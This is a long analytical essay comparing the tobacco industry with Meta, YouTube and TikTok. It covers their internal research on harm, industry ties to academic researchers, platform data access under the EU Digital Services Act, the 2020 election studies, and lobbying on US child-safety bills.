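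YouTube's documents mostly show that the company had measured little. In February 2018 its staff concluded that autoplay "could be potentially disrupting sleep patterns" and that limiting it at night might help. An employee reviewing the company's well-being tools in 2021 asked how YouTube measured well-being and answered, "we're not?" According to an undated draft about teenagers, nobody knew whether the app's break and bedtime reminders worked, and staff "haven't looked too deeply". The most incriminating quotation, that YouTube is "built with the intention of being addictive", comes from an employee's review of outside research and reflects those researchers' views, so it is poor evidence of what YouTube intended. Google called the plaintiffs' allegations "simply not true".

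### Meta's defence

Meta has argued that the methods in its own research were too weak to support the plaintiffs' conclusions, that critics quote the research selectively, and that the company used it to improve its products.

The first argument is largely right about the surveys, but it would be more persuasive if Meta had finished the experiment that its own staff thought could provide better evidence.

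The complaint about selective quotation is also right in several cases besides "one in three". Shayli Jimenez, the researcher who wrote "IG is a drug", testified that the exchange was sarcastic. An expert for the plaintiffs quoted the line "We give spinach to kids in China and opium to kids in America" from a TikTok document. TikTok told Politico that the document was only reporting a false claim made by others, and Tristan Harris had said something very similar on television. A Meta document from February 2018 reported that Facebook use was correlated with lower well-being, but that the relationship reversed when researchers followed people over time. A short quotation could easily have omitted the reversal.

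Publishing whole documents is the best answer to selective quotation, but Meta has been reluctant to do it. When the brief appeared in November 2025, the underlying papers were still secret, and Meta asked the court to strike them. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Some papers had already come out in the parallel California case. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) reported that Judge Carolyn Kuhl let lawyers display several companies' documents in open court on 28 October 2025. After the January release, the federal court made the audit proposal public in February 2026, and the plaintiffs filed more partly unsealed Meta exhibits on 27 March, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Tech Oversight Project's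 list of the January papers does not include the Mercury exhibits, so anyone relying on that release still has to judge the study from the plaintiffs' excerpts.

The third argument is that a company looks for problems in order to fix them. Raychoudhury said that internal slides highlighted the worst results for this reason, and listed nearly ten tools that Meta had introduced since 2018, including a dashboard of time spent and a mode that silences most notifications. Meta added reminders to take a break in 2021, parental controls in 2022 and stricter default settings for teenagers in 2024. It also published some unflattering research. *Social Comparison and Facebook*, by Burke, Cheng and de Gant, reported that among 38,000 people surveyed in 18 countries, those who compared themselves with others more often spent more time on Facebook. *Mindsets Matter*, by Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2022),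 reported a small negative correlation between time spent on Facebook and well-being.

These are real differences from a company that buried everything, but a list of tools doesn't show that they worked. Sattizahn wrote that, by Meta's own data, people in virtual reality overwhelmingly did not use parental supervision. TikTok's reminder cut use by a minute and a half a day, and YouTube had not checked for an effect. Nearly all these tools also leave the recommender system unchanged and rely on users to resist it. One Meta employee, quoted in the brief, thought the ranking of posts for teenagers should depend less on predicted viewing time and engagement, "which is how it currently works".

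### Three comparisons with tobacco

Cigarette companies knew much more about the harm their product did than Meta knew about its apps. By 1962, Alan Rodgman could call the evidence on smoking overwhelming because outside scientists and the industry's own grant-holders had reached the same result by several methods. Meta's researchers had many opinion surveys and one unfinished pilot. They had good reason to suspect that the apps harmed some teenagers, but they had not established it.

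The companies knew more about compulsive use. In December 2020 a senior data scientist at Meta, who had a doctorate in neuroscience and had taught a university course on addiction, read a colleague's summary of the evidence. The data scientist replied that some users were clearly "addicted to our products", and compared the apps' unpredictable rewards to those of slot machines. This reply is the closest document in Meta's files to Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo, but Yeaman was writing as general counsel about nicotine, which acts on every smoker, while the data scientist was one employee writing about "some" users in an internal discussion. Other Meta researchers had declined to use the word "addicted".

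The tobacco record shows much more clearly who stopped the research. Philip Morris's lawyers advised it to end its animal research on nicotine, and managers then closed DeNoble's laboratory. The Mercury excerpts do not reveal who made the decision. Clegg's question shows that Meta's head of public policy was discussing how to interpret the result, which is unusual for a purely scientific matter, but he was questioning the official explanation. The accounts of Meta's virtual reality research resemble the tobacco case more closely. If Savage and Sattizahn are right, Meta's lawyers decided in advance which questions were too dangerous to ask, much as the cigarette companies' lawyers once did. Meta denies this, and no court has yet tested their accounts as Judge Kessler tested DeNoble's.

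The tobacco and social media companies differ most in what they said publicly. For decades cigarette makers told smokers that nobody had proved a link with cancer, a claim their own scientists did not believe. Meta has usually taken a more defensible position. Instagram said that the evidence on well-being is "mixed" and that "no single study is going to be conclusive", and many independent scientists would have agreed. The answer "No" to the Senate is the clearest exception, and plaintiffs have accused Meta of other deceptions. In her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to rule on specific statements in the states' case because neither side had identified them. She ordered the states to do so before trial.

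## Who funds outside research on social media, and who controls the data?

If outside scientists agree with Instagram that the evidence is "mixed", their agreement counts for less if social media companies pay many of them or decide what they can study. Tobacco companies influenced outside scientists mainly with money. Social media companies also fund researchers, but they hold most of the data too, an advantage cigarette makers lacked.

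### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), a study of technology companies, is named after Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris covertly recruited experts on second-hand smoke. The title replaces the doctor's coat with the programmer's hoodie.

"The Grey Hoodie Project" lists four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities, and looks for a counterpart to each among technology companies: a responsible image, influence over what universities did, influence over what scientists studied, and a supply of friendly academics. Some of the matches are close. Both industries, for example, used ties to academics to appear responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised Congress that independent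 academics would study the abuse of social media in elections.

Other parallels are weaker. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling cigarettes to a minor. Several technology companies sponsor the main machine-learning conference, so they could apply similar pressure, but the sponsorship does not show that they have.

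To measure industry funding, Abdalla and Abdalla listed 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. A wider count also included past jobs, internships and funding during a professor's own training. They classed professors who published too little information as "unknown" and left them out of the percentages.

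| Professors | Direct funding | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages are probably too high. A single grant on a website was enough for a "yes", whereas a "no" required a fairly complete CV, so the unknown group probably contains more people without ties. If none of the unknown professors had any, the figures for all computer scientists would fall to 29% and 47%. The table also shows little evidence that companies target potential critics for funding, since professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI researchers.

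Abdalla and Abdalla admit that their sample of four elite universities does not represent all of academia. They do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research, because no lawsuit had produced internal documents like those that revealed the tobacco companies' motives. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to demonstrate than a smoker's death. They kept the tobacco comparison partly for its "negative gut reaction", because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway them. That is a reasonable way to get attention, but it makes the comparison a poor guide to how much research is distorted.

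### Ties in the leading journals

The professors in that study worked on computer science in general. The newest count for social media research is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026). They collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched public records for the 1,210 authors' links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. An article had a "disclosable tie" if, within the period covered by its journal's rules (three to five years), one of these companies had employed or funded any of its authors, or an author had published with a company's employees.

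By this test, 49% of the articles had a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text, and only 13% formally declared a competing interest. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared that they had no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Only 21% of the authors had a link to industry, but one such author is enough to give a whole article a tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Scientists with industry ties also judge other scientists' work, and they edited about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. None of these editors' ties appeared in the published articles.

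Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. They assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, so this estimate is much less certain than the 49%.

Even the 49% depends on what counts as a tie. The most common kind was having written a paper with a company employee, which many scientists would not consider a conflict of interest. Money from Google also counted when the article was about Facebook. But public records also miss ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

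Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared only research topics, so their study does not show that industry ties changed anyone's conclusions. Barnes and Bero, by contrast, found that reviewers with tobacco ties nearly always concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful. In social media research, ties were unusually common in studies of why people share misinformation and unusually rare in studies of how platforms work. This fits the idea that companies fund research on users' behaviour to distract from their products. But the companies may simply have supported people who already studied users, and research on mental health had about the expected share of ties.

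The team disclosed that two of its four members belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft. Bak-Coleman wants journals to audit the social media research they have published and correct the record, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). An audit would be useful because outsiders cannot check individual cases without the team's data, which the team withheld to protect the scientists' privacy.

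### Studying a feed without permission

Epidemiologists discovered that smoking kills without the tobacco companies' help, by asking people how much they smoked and then tracking deaths among them. Researchers can study social media in a similar way by surveying teenagers or paying people to stop using Facebook. But these methods study the app as a whole. To learn whether the recommender system does harm, rather than, say, messages from classmates, a researcher needs to know what each person saw. Ideally the researcher would also change the ranking for some users and not others, which is very hard without the company's cooperation.

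In the mid-2010s, most platforms gave researchers a good deal of data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a researcher's software request it directly. In 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had collected it through a personality quiz, and most of the people affected had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. The scandal gave companies a serious reason to restrict researchers' access, which was also convenient for them.

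New York University's Ad Observatory tried to study advertising on Facebook without relying on the company for data. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, so that researchers could see how political campaigns chose their audiences. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their earlier essay on technology research, describe this as a lawsuit, but Facebook did not sue.

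Facebook said that the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to it, and that the company was following a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The researchers replied that the only such people were advertisers, whose names were already on their advertisements. Within days, the commission wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had been studying the project for months and could have judged it on its merits, though it may still have wanted a simple rule against all automated collection because it cannot easily tell careful university research from data collection like Cambridge Analytica's.

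CrowdTangle was a Meta tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading. Meta closed it in 2024, a year after X ended free access for academics (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture, rather than citing privacy, which was a weak argument because the posts were public. It also said that a replacement, the Meta Content Library, was better for research. The library shows how many views a post received, which CrowdTangle did not, but researchers have to apply for access and work inside a controlled system, and most news organisations do not qualify.

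Access usually comes with conditions, too. Companies typically require researchers to delete any post the platform has removed. This protects users who regret a post, but it makes researchers lose many of the worst posts and underestimate how common they are. X told some researchers to delete all the data already collected or pay $42,000 a month.

The privacy argument is strongest for records of what individuals looked at and clicked on, which can reveal a person's health or politics. Facebook offered researchers some data of this kind, in aggregated form, through Social Science One, the project that followed Zuckerberg's promise to Congress. Researchers waited almost two years for the data and had published several papers before they learned that it omitted about half of the American users it should have covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but they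 note that Facebook was giving private companies less restricted data at the time, which makes its caution with academics harder to explain.

In a newer project, Meta agreed to give four research teams data about teenagers' use of Instagram, but the teams may not ask for the posts those teenagers saw. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta's own staff had found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside teams could not repeat that analysis. A list of everything a 15-year-old has viewed is sensitive, but Meta could classify the posts itself and share only the percentages.

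### The 2020 election studies

The most ambitious collaboration so far took place around the 2020 American presidential election. Professors Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of outside academics that worked with Meta's researchers. Meta agreed that it could not block unwelcome findings, but it helped choose the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner nevertheless called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking".

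In the best-known experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, some randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political views did not become measurably less polarised. The researchers concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation, but warned that three months may be too short to tell.

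Only Meta could have allowed this experiment, and only Meta knew exactly how the feed was ranking posts at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed during the study, which the experiment's published paper did not report. The changes were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Using other data from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the four months after election day.

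This matters because the experiment used the ranked feed as its baseline. The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share without them would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, of the chronological feed's. The gap would then have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the election came nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also measured untrustworthiness differently.

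The ranked feed would therefore still have come out ahead, but by a smaller margin. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group, the original authors replied that their results still stood, though they "might have been different" under a different algorithm. The experiment partly tested an emergency version of Facebook, so its finding on polarisation is also less general than it looked.

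There is no evidence that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and *The New York Times* had reported on some of the changes in December 2020. The academics had published their plans in advance, which stops researchers from quietly changing a study to get a better result. But no rule required Meta to record changes to its algorithm, and the dates and effects of most of the 63 are still not public. Bagchi's team found the problem only because Meta had shared a second set of data, which they say Meta had not updated since 2022.

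A separate experiment in the project paid people to leave Facebook for the six weeks before the election. They were slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The correction was sound practice, since a researcher who tests twenty outcomes should expect about one false positive. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta had used a looser threshold in an earlier study of Facebook's benefits. Two Stanford economists led the election experiment, however, so the difference need not reflect Meta's policy. Still, a reader who looks only for the word "significant" would think better of Facebook than the results justify.

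### Europe's right of access

In the European Union, researchers no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill for data. The Digital Services Act covers platforms that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The platforms must assess "systemic risks", including harm to minors and to people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 gives researchers who study these risks two ways to get data.

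Researchers apply to the platform for access to public data, such as posts that anyone can see. Bruns, a media scholar, reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The decision established that platforms cannot use high prices or contractual bans on scraping to keep researchers out, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

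The other route, open since October 2025, covers data that is not public. It could give social media researchers data that they usually lack and that tobacco researchers never needed. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* lists the history of what a recommender system showed each user among the data covered. A national regulator, rather than the company, decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interest in the work, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes most of the decisions.

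In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, which they submitted on the day the system opened. They asked for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator turned them down on five of seven criteria. They had failed even to prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They accept much of the blame and now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start. This advice is sensible but favours large universities that can afford the legal help.

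Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German research institute, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Even after approval, a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request on grounds of security or trade secrets. Platforms had lobbied against the rules by arguing that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, though Weller observed that the same companies regularly sell such data.

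Researchers outside the EU can apply as well, provided they study risks within it. In Britain, a taskforce on access to social media data concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta accepted new limits on teenagers' use in its American settlement, and Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, asks who will be able to check whether they work.

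Applicants under Article 40 also have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller found these superficial. Researchers have asked in particular for the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares what they do. A company that has tested a feed with and without autoplay may already have much of the evidence an outside scientist would need years to collect.

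## How did each industry resist regulation?

The platforms lobbied against Europe's data-access rules and lost, but they have so far had more success in the United States. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and Congress had not passed it by October 2026. Tobacco companies held off strong laws for much longer, and their internal files show in unusual detail how they did it.

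### The Policy Dystopia Model

In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016) analysed 65 papers on how tobacco companies fought taxes and marketing restrictions. They split the text into the smallest ideas that made sense alone, labelled each one an argument or a technique, and grouped these into broader strategies.

Companies present a proposed law as the start of a disaster. They exaggerate the harm it would do and claim that society as a whole would suffer: shops will close, smugglers will prosper, courts will strike the law down, and the state will interfere in everything. They also play down its benefits, saying that the evidence is weak or that a voluntary code is already enough, and they say little about their own profits. They promote these arguments through alliances, favourable research, lawsuits and access to politicians. They aim first to defeat the law.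 If they cannot, they try to delay it, weaken it or make the next one harder to pass.

The model is a poor test of whether another industry is behaving badly. Ulucanlar and colleagues started by rejecting the idea that corporate lobbying is open and honest. That is reasonable for tobacco, but for any other industry it presumes the bad behavior the test is supposed to detect. Arguments on their list can also be true. Higher cigarette taxes do encourage some smuggling, and a law on social media may violate the First Amendment. Lobbying is lawful and almost every industry does it, and most companies that oppose a law call it costly and ineffective.

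The tobacco companies were more distinctive in promoting measures they knew to be useless and in hiding who was speaking. A 1989 Philip Morris document includes the line "We will need to talk in a variety of voices" and lists independent scientists and "the smoker" among them. Resistance to regulation is specifically like tobacco's when a company privately disbelieves its own case or hides that it is behind it.

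### Voluntary codes

Britain relied on voluntary agreements with the tobacco industry for about twenty years. Under the first, in 1972, packets carried "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Warnings became compulsory only in 1991, after a European directive that the British government had opposed, and they covered just 6% of the packet. According to Gilmore and colleagues, a 1989 planning document for a large British-based company shows that the industry knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. The industry promoted them to prevent binding rules and keep its access to ministers. In Uzbekistan in 1994, British American Tobacco persuaded the government to replace a planned tobacco law with a voluntary advertising code.

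The nearest equivalent on social media is Instagram's Teen Accounts, a set of default restrictions that Meta introduced in September 2024, while Congress was considering the Kids Online Safety Act. Critics in Congress accused Meta of trying to sap the bill's momentum, according to *Working the Refs*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group highly critical of the company. The timing is consistent with that accusation, but Meta may also have been responding to years of complaints.

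Teen Accounts do more than hint at a health benefit, because they change the product by making a teenager's account private by default and limiting who can message it. But *The Washington Post* reported that teenagers with these accounts still saw posts about sex, alcohol and drugs. Meta objected that another critical study, by the campaign group Accountable Tech, was subjective and used only a few adult testers, KION reported. The company later updated its restrictions.

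Meta has used voluntary measures to argue against laws. When Australia was drafting its Online Safety Act, Meta's submission stressed what the company already did for young users, including a $1 million donation to an anti-bullying programme. But no public document shows Meta's managers dismissing Teen Accounts as useless, which is how the 1989 document described the British codes. The evidence on TikTok is closer to that, if Kentucky's complaint is accurate, because the company's measures of success for a time-limit tool included public trust but not time spent on the app.

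When Meta settled with 52 attorneys general in August 2026, it described the terms as a "new industry standard" and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt them (Meta, 2026). *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (Techdirt, 2026) accused the company in its headline of paying to write the rules for its rivals. Meta may well hope that legislators will copy terms it can accept. Unlike the British codes, though, a settlement binds the company that signs it.

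### Pre-emption

Tobacco companies resisted regulation by backing pre-emptive laws, which stop lower levels of government from making their own rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission drew up a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a milder warning on packets alone, and barred the states from requiring any other. One state legislature is much easier to lobby than several hundred councils, and in the 1980s and 1990s the companies backed state laws that stopped towns and cities from passing stronger ones.

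Child-safety bills in Congress have raised the same issue. A House committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in March 2026 on a party-line vote. In June, Democrat Frank Pallone negotiated a compromise that changed the bill's pre-emption clause so that states could pass stricter laws, and the House passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

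Senator Maria Cantwell still feared that the House bill would let companies get lawsuits thrown out, including cases like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California (Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026). Pallone said the clause was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws. Both could be right, since a clause that protects state laws may leave judges to decide what happens to private lawsuits. With cigarettes, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the federal law on warnings blocked some claims by smokers that advertisements should have told them more.

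It is unclear whether the platforms asked for the original clause. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Meta and Google both lobbied on children's online safety bills in early 2026. However, companies do not have to state what they requested on American disclosure forms. Platforms also have a legitimate reason to want one national rule, since they would otherwise have to run different versions of their apps in different states. The clause that passed the House is the opposite of what tobacco companies sought.

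### Lobbying and the Kids Online Safety Act

Meta spends more on federal lobbying than any other big technology company. The quarterly figures in Axios (2025) and Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) add up to about $26 million for 2025. Meta spent another $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and nearly $6 million in the second. By then it was paying 86 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress (Issue One). They also lobbied on artificial intelligence, privacy and computer chips, so the totals don't show how much Meta spent lobbying on child safety. Companies with fewer other interests spent far less. In the first quarter of 2026, Snap spent $400,000 and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, spent $1.6 million (Tech Oversight Project).

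The House and Senate disagree mainly about a "duty of care". The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). The harms include eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The House bill would require "reasonable policies" for a shorter list of harms, including threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling. It leaves out most of the harms at issue in the lawsuits against the platforms, although it would require platforms to offer controls over features that encourage compulsive use.

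NetChoice, the platforms' trade group, dislikes both bills but prefers the House version. Its director of government affairs, Zach Lilly, said the House had genuinely tried to improve on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime". Preferring the weaker bill fits the Policy Dystopia Model, but almost any regulated industry would do the same.

The Senate passed an earlier version of its bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the current version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Senator Richard Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. By 9 October the two chambers were still split, and members of each refused to compromise on the duty of care (Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids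 social media ban in lame duck*, 2026). If the chambers do not agree before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both bills will lapse.

Industry lobbying may have contributed to the delay, but others oppose the bills for their own reasons. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that a platform cannot give minors special protection without finding out which users are minors. Many services would then ask everyone for a passport or a face scan, or guess their ages from their activity. Writing on Techdirt, Mullin also objected to the House bill's rules on private and encrypted messages. Other critics fear that a platform with a legal duty to prevent depression would delete posts about it, including helpful ones.

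These groups have also attacked the House bill, which the industry prefers, so it is hard to dismiss them as speaking for the industry. Their concern has no close parallel in the history of smoking, because laws on cigarette advertising restricted what the companies could say, while a law on social media may affect what millions of users can say and read.

### Allied groups

Tobacco companies had trouble persuading people in their own name, so they worked through other groups. In 1983 their lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, set up a Labor Management Committee as a buffer between the industry and the trade unions it wanted as allies against cigarette taxes. The companies also supported campaigns against domestic violence so that women's organisations would stay neutral on smoking. Ulucanlar and colleagues found more than 50 such alliances with groups that had no business interest in tobacco,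 and at least 15 organisations that posed as grassroots movements.

In Canada, R.J. Reynolds created both a group to campaign against cigarette smuggling and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed.

Meta's best-known ally was the National PTA, the American parent-teacher association. The PTA's president praised Teen Accounts in Meta's announcement, which did not mention that Meta was a national sponsor of the association. Meta later said that the groups it supports disclose the funding on their websites and that its own help pages list the partnerships.

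The PTA said it did not endorse any platform and wanted a "seat at the table" when companies made decisions about children. In February 2026 it told members it would stop seeking money from Meta, citing "heightened public scrutiny and legal cases" (Tech Transparency Project's *Changed Policy*, 2026). TikTok also sponsored the PTA. In emails from the lawsuits, TikTok staff wrote that the PTA's chief executive would "do press statements for us", according to Tech Oversight Project (2025). The emails show what TikTok expected in return for its sponsorship, but not what the PTA had agreed to.

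The practice extended beyond parents' associations. Meta and Google spent tens of millions of dollars on work with children's brands such as Sesame Street, the Girl Scouts and *Highlights* magazine, which taught children to use technology in moderation (Rozen, 2026, *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*).

In Australia, Meta funds an anti-bullying group called Project Rockit. After the country banned social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, the group's chief executive, Lucy Thomas, criticised the law on television without mentioning Meta's funding. Thomas told the Tech Transparency Project that the group's position was entirely independent and that many academics shared it. In January 2025, Project Rockit and ConnectSafely, an American group that Meta also funds, publicly raised concerns about Meta's decision to end its fact-checking programme and moderate less. This is some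 evidence of Project Rockit's independence, since a front group would be unlikely to criticise its sponsor in public.

The closest match to tobacco's hidden allies is the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups. It wrote model legislation for the App Store Accountability Act, which would make Apple and Google, rather than apps such as Instagram, check users' ages and obtain parents' consent. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the coalition, according to three people familiar with the arrangement (Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*). A fact sheet promoting the bill from Senator Mike Lee's office cites a poll in which 88% of parents wanted app stores to require their approval, and attributes the poll only to the coalition.

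Meta had openly campaigned for the same idea in 2023, using a survey in which 79% of parents wanted to approve downloads (Fortune, 2023). If Bloomberg's sources are right, Meta later concealed its part in promoting it. But anonymous sources are much weaker evidence than the tobacco industry's internal files, and others also helped write the bill. Thayer (2025), who runs the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, writes that the institute helped design the bill's legal framework.

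Meta also differed from the tobacco industry in wanting a new law, which would put the burden on other companies. Those companies have fought back. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group that Apple helps to fund, attacked Meta's "wildly expensive lobbying campaign" and said the bill would cost everyone else $70 billion. Cigarette makers mostly kept a united front through the Tobacco Institute, but technology companies have reason to expose one another's allies, which makes a secret campaign harder to sustain.

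### Youth programmes and parental controls

From the 1980s, tobacco companies ran programmes to discourage teenagers from smoking, often with governments as partners. Gilmore and colleagues write that internal documents show the real purpose was to fight regulation. Studies found that the programmes either had no effect or increased smoking among young people.

In 2006 Melanie Wakefield and colleagues compared surveys of teenagers in different parts of the United States with how often tobacco companies' smoking prevention advertisements appeared on television there. Results were worst for advertisements that urged parents to talk to their children about smoking. Where older teenagers had more exposure to these, they thought smoking less harmful and were more likely to have smoked in the past month. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the places could explain part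 of the result, but it gives no sign that the advertisements helped. The Tobacco Institute had once considered studying how children saw smoking, but dropped the idea because it doubted the results would be favorable.

Meta also directs much of its public effort at parents. The Tech Transparency Project found that it has paid for PTA events and parents' guides, and that some influencers with ties to the company promote both its safety features and the app-store bills. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) accuses Meta of paying influencers and parent groups to spread its message in countries considering or introducing bans for children. Like the tobacco programmes, this work makes parents responsible for a product the company designed.

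Parental controls, however, could do some good, whereas an advertisement cannot make a cigarette safer. A daily limit of an hour is useful if the child cannot easily get around it. The evidence that such tools work is thin. Meta's MYST study found no link between parental supervision and teenagers' control over their use, and few parents of headset users turned supervision on. Meta could learn much more by inviting a random selection of parents to use the controls and comparing their children with the rest. If it had run such a trial, found no benefit and kept promoting the tools as a reason not to legislate, the resemblance to tobacco's youth programmes would be strong, but no public document shows that it did.

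### Suing to stop new laws

Tobacco companies often sued, or threatened to, even when they expected to lose. A British American Tobacco document advised using arguments from trade treaties to lobby governments, even when those arguments were "not conclusive in themselves". In the 1990s, the companies delayed large warnings on Canadian cigarette packets for 11 months by invoking trade agreements. Gannon and colleagues point out that a company can lose such a case and still profit from the delay.

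NetChoice and its members have challenged many state laws on children's accounts, children's data and warning labels, and have often won at an early stage. In 2024, for example, a federal judge blocked Utah's law on minors' use of social media. In a declaration for that case, Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, cited a parents' guide by ConnectSafely as evidence of the company's commitment to teenagers. She said that Meta "collaborates" with the group but did not mention that Meta also funds it. The omission was material because a judge would probably give less weight to a guide from a group that the company pays.

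The technology industry's lawsuits look less like tobacco's. Judges have accepted some of NetChoice's constitutional arguments, and civil liberties groups with no profits to protect make similar ones. Child-advocacy groups have taken the other side. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), for example, supported California against TikTok and Meta over the state's law on personalised feeds. The platforms benefit from delay whether or not they are sincere, because a law has no effect while a court has it on hold. Showing that they sued in bad faith would require something like the British American Tobacco document, in which the company admits that its argument is weak. No such document from a platform is public, and attorney-client privilege would probably protect one if it existed.

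## Is a feed built for engagement addictive in the way a cigarette is?

The California act that TikTok and Meta are fighting has the word "Addiction" in its title. Addiction to cigarettes has a clear physical basis, because nicotine acts on the brain and smokers who stop feel worse within hours. Cigarette makers also learned to adjust how much nicotine reached a smoker and how quickly. Platforms adjust their feeds far more often and with better measurements, but showing that users have lost control is much harder than showing that they are enjoying themselves.

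### Controlling the dose

Tobacco leaves differ in how much nicotine they contain, so a manufacturer can raise or lower the nicotine in a cigarette by changing the blend. Modern blends include reconstituted tobacco, a paper-like sheet made from stems and scraps. *Cigarette Smoke, Bacteria, Mold, Microbial Toxins, and Chronic Lung Inflammation* lists the sheet among many changes in cigarette design, along with ammonia and menthol, which makes smoke less irritating for beginners.

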